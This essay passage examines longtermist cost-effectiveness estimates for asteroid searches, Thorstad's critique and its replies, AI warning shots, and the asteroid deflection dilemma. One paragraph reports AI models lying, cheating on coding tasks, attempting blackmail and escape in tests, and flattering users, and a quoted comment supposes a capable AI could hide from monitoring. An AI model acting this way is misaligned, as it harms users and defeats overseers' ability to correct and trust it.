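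The extinction version uses the same formula with different numbers. The chance of an impact is now 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry takes the human future to contain 10¹⁴ lives, or ten billion people per century for a million years, and assumes a 1 percent chance that the impact would end it. The expected loss is therefore 10¹² lives:

$600 million ÷ (1/1,500,000 × 10¹² × 1/20) = $18,000 per life

For a future in which humanity instead spreads through the solar system, Newberry assumes 10²⁷ future lives, and each dollar spent on the search saves about 500 million of them. The estimated value of the search is now ten trillion times higher, without any new facts about asteroids. Newberry treats the first calculation as a robust lower bound on the value of the search and the extinction version as a tentative upper bound.

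He compares these results with the roughly $9 million at which government programmes value a life and the roughly $3,500 that the most effective traditional charities need to save one. The search is easily worthwhile by the government figure, but whether it does better than the charities depends on the choice of inputs. Greaves and MacAskill use malaria nets as their benchmark, at about 0.025 lives saved per $100. Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives and a cost of $71 million, they find that the survey saved about 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as the nets. At Newberry's $600 million, it would have saved about 0.006, less than a quarter as many as the nets.

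### The price of finding the rest

Newberry also estimated the value of finding the remaining asteroids, at an assumed cost of $1.2 billion. For those between one and ten kilometres wide, he multiplied the remaining 1 in 120,000 risk by 1.9 billion deaths, which gives about 16,000 expected deaths, and divided the cost by that number to get around $75,000 per life. But this leaves out the 1 in 20, as if finding an asteroid were enough to stop it. Restoring the factor gives

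$1.2 billion ÷ (1/120,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) ≈ $1.5 million per life

The extinction estimate has a bigger error. Newberry treats Ord's 1 in 150 million as the chance that an asteroid causes extinction, although it is the chance of an impact, so the 1 percent disappears along with the 1 in 20. The result is just under $1,800 per life, which would make the next search ten times better value than the last one, even though it costs twice as much and addresses a hundredth of the risk. With both factors restored, the figure is

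$1.2 billion ÷ (1/150,000,000 × 10¹⁴ × 1/100 × 1/20) = $3.6 million per life

Newberry warned that the paper was a working draft and probably contained errors. The past estimates are unaffected, and even the corrected future ones are below $9 million. But finding the remaining large asteroids no longer looks competitive with charity unless the future holds far more than 10¹⁴ lives.

Greaves and MacAskill keep both factors and get the same result, 0.00003 lives per $100. They accept that on this estimate of the future, further asteroid searches don't support strong longtermism, their more demanding thesis that what we do now matters mainly for its effects on the far future. The searches do support it if the future holds at least 10¹⁸ lives.

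They then apply the same reasoning to other risks, still assuming 10¹⁴ future lives. They estimate that $100 spent preparing for pandemics saves 0.02 lives, and that $100 spent making advanced AI safe saves 100. On these figures, AI safety spending saves over three million times as many lives per dollar as searching for the remaining asteroids. But the asteroid figure is based on a measured population of objects with known orbits, while for AI safety, they write, "There is no hard quantitative evidence". They rely instead on surveys of experts and on their own judgement that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

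## Whether the lesson carries over to other risks

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, grants much of what Greaves and MacAskill say about asteroids but objects to extending it to other risks.

Thorstad's target is "swamping longtermism," which holds for a given choice when the best option is both longtermist and swamping. An option is longtermist if its expected effects on the very long-run future are close to the best available, perhaps at least 90 percent of the maximum. It is swamping if its expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of any option. Thorstad thinks swamping longtermism may have been true of funding the Spaceguard Survey, but that the survey is an unusual case.

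### Why asteroids may be a special case

Thorstad thinks three things usually stop long-term effects from dominating a decision. One, which he calls rapid diminution, is that the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. If the long-term effects of a donation follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million, and the chance of saving billions adds practically nothing to the average. As evidence, he points out that even enormous events can leave little trace. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in population or poverty between the most and least damaged areas.

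Washing out is the cancellation of possible good effects by possible bad ones. Rome's sack of Carthage changed Western history, but it is still very hard to say whether for better or worse. To show how poor evidence should shrink a forecast, Thorstad borrows a model from the economists Gabaix and Laibson. Someone begins with no idea whether an action will help or harm, then gets a noisy forecast that it will produce a benefit of s. The best estimate is now D × s, where

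D = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the noise ÷ variance of the real effects)

If the noise has 99 times the variance of the real effects, D is 0.01, and a forecast of a million lives saved should count as 10,000.

Option unawareness means that people can only choose among options they know about. Treating seventeen particular children against blindness, on exactly the right days, may greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 can't know that, so their actual choice is between half a dozen charities.

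The Spaceguard Survey largely avoids all three problems. Extinction is permanent, astronomers have a good record of predicting the distant future, and by 1992 they had a workable plan. The only question of value is whether it would be good for humanity to continue. Thorstad finds the case for work on engineered pandemics and AI weaker, because the evidence is thinner and attempts to help can backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. In late 2023 the longtermists on its board complained about the company's approach to safety and lost their seats. Thorstad suggests that the money may have helped to fund a company that will develop dangerous AI.

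He is right about the evidence. Estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth agree fairly closely. For an extinction-level pandemic, Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie whose three methods give anything from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 over the next hundred years, a 12,000-fold range. (The comparison flatters asteroids a little, since the chance that an impact would cause extinction is also a guess.)

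Even a heavily discounted estimate can be large. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety, assuming only 10¹⁴ future lives, is 4,000 times their figure for malaria nets. If we treat the AI figure as a raw forecast, the discount factor D would have to fall to 1/4,000 to make the two equal, which requires noise with a standard deviation about 63 times that of the real effects. Thorstad's conclusion follows if forecasts about AI are that noisy, but anyone who thinks they are less noisy needs another argument for it.

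He poses a dilemma. If existential risks are low, it is hard to find a catastrophe to prevent. If they are high, preventing one achieves little because another will soon follow. Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six, according to The Economist's *The world should think better about catastrophic and existential risks*. If all of that were extinction risk and it stayed at that level, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, or one 2,000th of 10¹⁴.

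*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, replies that a constant rate is the wrong model. The danger from asteroids accumulates as long as people are exposed to it. The danger from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may instead be confined to a transition and largely end if humanity survives. If the one-in-six risk comes only once, the expected future shrinks by a sixth instead of 2,000-fold. This disagreement matters more than anything astronomers could settle. It also affects the asteroid case because, as Thorstad concedes in a footnote, preventing an impact is worth much less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards.

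### The figure of seven dollars

Thorstad's friendly treatment of the Spaceguard Survey includes an error in the survey's favour. He assumes a cost of $70 million, at least 10¹³ future lives, one impact by an asteroid over a kilometre wide every 6,000 centuries, and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would cause extinction. From these he gets a cost of about $7 per future life. But the expected loss in the next century is

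10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,667 lives

and $70 million divided by 1,667 is about $42,000 per life. His footnote says that he multiplied by the chance of an impact, but $7 is what results from leaving it out. The figure goes back to a working paper, Thorstad (2021), and is still there in the manuscript accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

The difference is large enough to reverse Thorstad's comparison at that end of the range. He sets "several dollars" per life against the several thousand that a good charity needs. At $42,000, the charity saves lives more cheaply, even if advance warning always prevented extinction. Thorstad puts the cost at $7,000 if the chance of preparing successfully is only one in a thousand, but the correct figure is $42 million. With larger estimates of the number of future lives, which go up to 10⁵⁵, the survey is still far cheaper per life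 saved.

This makes Thorstad's one favourable example less secure, because it too now depends on how many people will ever live. It does not answer his criticism of the wider longtermist claims. The example also simplifies the history, since Thorstad pictures Congress deciding in the early 1990s whether to fund the survey, which is not how the survey came about.

### The reply from donations

Mathers (2025) asked the EA Forum, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*? A commenter called trammell answered that Greaves and MacAskill had refuted *The scope of longtermism* before Thorstad wrote it.

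Greaves and MacAskill's example of an individual donor refutes this. They treat her choice as a scaled-down version of society's. If $1 billion lowers the chance of an asteroid collision by 1 in 120,000, then $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 12 billion. She could give the money to asteroid defence nonprofits such as the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation. Asteroid monitoring is therefore an option whenever anyone decides where to give a dollar. If it does more than twice as much long-term good as the best charity does in the short term, as trammell claims, then longtermism holds for every such decision. Thorstad's three factors can't block this conclusion, since he has already said that they barely affect asteroids.

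The logic is sound, but its premise requires more future lives than Trammell's phrase "relatively low estimates" suggests. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for further asteroid searching, a donation does as much good as one spent on malaria nets only if the future holds about 9 × 10¹⁶ lives, and twice as much at about 2 × 10¹⁷. They would say this is easy to reach, because even a one-in-five-billion chance of humanity filling the solar system, with 10²⁷ lives, would be enough, and that chance would be hard to rule out. Still, the case with the best evidence in the field then rests on a remote possibility, which Greaves and MacAskill admit is a reasonable worry.

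Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, and that trammell was defending it with an example whose premises are quite different. Trammell replied that he was only pointing out a gap in Thorstad's paper, not defending work on AI or even longtermism. I think both are right. Some donations may well pass the longtermist test because of asteroids, but this is almost no evidence about whether AI or pandemic work would pass it. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, draw a similar distinction between the limited longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive kind, and leave open which is more plausible.

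Another difference, raised in the same discussion, is that people who watch asteroids need not worry about asteroids "becoming sneaky in response to us monitoring them". A terrorist with a pathogen can hide from a search, and a sufficiently capable AI might too.

### Whether disasters teach people to prepare

Nobody can learn from an extinction, so any lesson has to come from a smaller disaster or a near miss, often called a warning shot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, doubt that AI will produce a useful one. They explain why in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

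They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people time to stop it. Any disaster that people survive would almost certainly involve a much weaker system, so survivors could easily draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a devastating bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say this proved the need to build better AI quickly for defence against pandemics.

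People can learn more from small asteroids than from weaker AIs, because small asteroids do the same kind of damage as larger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. By August 2025, AI models had lied, cheated on coding problems and, in laboratory tests, tried blackmail and escape. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug", and expect each slightly more competent escape attempt to seem like old news. Their assessment doesn't cover how companies and governments have responded since then.

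Even a clear failure may be hard to learn from. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant pipe. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the company retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Their example is chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases in which users had suffered psychosis or killed themselves.

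There is some evidence that experience helps. The Economist wrote during the covid-19 pandemic that countries hit hard by SARS had mostly done better against covid than countries that had escaped it. An American space-weather official told the magazine that electricity companies at high latitudes take solar storms more seriously because of events like the Quebec blackout of 1989. The SARS comparison is plausible and fits Clarke's story, but it is a single sentence without figures, and the countries also differed in other ways.

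Yudkowsky and Soares take covid as evidence for the opposite view. Before the pandemic, some experts already feared that a dangerous virus would escape from a laboratory, especially one doing gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Researchers still dispute whether covid came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 such research was continuing around the world with few restrictions.

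These two accounts of covid are compatible. The countries hit by SARS had to repeat something they had recently done, against a similar virus. Restricting gain-of-function research would have meant acting on a disputed cause, against the wishes of people who value the work. An AI disaster would probably be more like the second case. The Economist makes the related point that nobody will have any experience of truly novel risks to build on.

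Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a small AI disaster could lead to a strong response if enough people in government were ready with one. They note that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. The astronomers of 1992 are a more encouraging precedent, because their plan was ready when the Jupiter impact brought them attention.

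### When the defence is itself a danger

Both of Clarke's Spaceguards are benign, and nobody in the novels deliberately steers an asteroid toward the Earth. Sagan and Ostro (1994) worried in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that someone could use deflection technology to do this, a problem now known as the deflection dilemma. They accept that making an asteroid hit the Earth is harder than making it miss, but not by orders of magnitude.

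Sagan and Ostro considered how an attacker could steer an asteroid into the Earth by setting off a series of nuclear explosions near it and tracking it carefully after each one. They calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070. Among the hundred or so large asteroids then known, only about one per century would come close enough to use. With a full catalogue of 2,000, an attacker might need to wait only a few years. The search would therefore help an attacker find a suitable asteroid, although Sagan and Ostro still supported it. They also feared that thousands of harmless near misses would frighten the public into demanding defences against threats that did not exist.

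One argument against building a deflection system early compares the odds of an impact with the odds of misuse. Suppose the system would stop every natural impact, and an attack using it would kill as many people as an impact. If the natural odds are 1 in 5,000 per century, building the system makes people safer only if the chance of misuse is lower than that. By Ord's estimates, the search for large asteroids has since lowered the odds of an impact 24-fold, to 1 in 120,000, which weakens the case for keeping a defence on standby because the chance of misuse would now have to be below that figure.

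Sagan and Ostro therefore recommended waiting until astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit before building a defence. That would probably leave decades to respond, with cheaper and safer technology. Comets from the outer solar system are the exception, because astronomers would have little warning of them. But Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against comets was probably unaffordable and would introduce even less acceptable risks.

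Ord raises the same dilemma in *The Precipice*. The donor-advice organisation Founders Pledge quotes him in a late 2024 post, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* (SSSB stands for small solar system body). He says that no other existential risk is "as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets", but also that methods for deflecting them away from Earth could send them towards it. The post argues that Sagan exaggerated this danger, and traces the idea to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s.

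Asteroids would make poor weapons for most governments. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that an asteroid is indiscriminate, hard to obtain, usable only once and difficult to hide. It is also slow, so the political situation could change completely before it arrived. The defender has an advantage too, because the attacker must steer the asteroid into Earth while the defender only has to make it miss. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had suggested that deliberate deflection of an asteroid towards Earth might be the greatest threat from space this century, but revised its page in response to these arguments.

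The reply is convincing for governments with ordinary military aims. Sagan and Ostro were more worried about someone like Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people would need to survive. Such a person might not care that an asteroid is indiscriminate. Founders Pledge answers that anyone bent on mass murder has cheaper options, especially contagious biological weapons. That is a reason to worry less about asteroids, but not about mass murder by other means. The defender's advantage also depends on having a deflection system. If the world had taken Sagan and Ostro's advice, nobody would have one, although an attacker would then have to develop the technology alone.

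People can search for asteroids first and build the dangerous technology for deflecting them later, if they ever need it. With pandemics and AI, studying the risk is harder to separate from creating something dangerous. Scientists who defend gain-of-function research say that it helps them prepare for new diseases, but the experiments create viruses that could escape. AI companies do much of their safety research on the same systems they are trying to make more powerful, and no one can calculate how many decades are left, as astronomers can from an asteroid's orbit.
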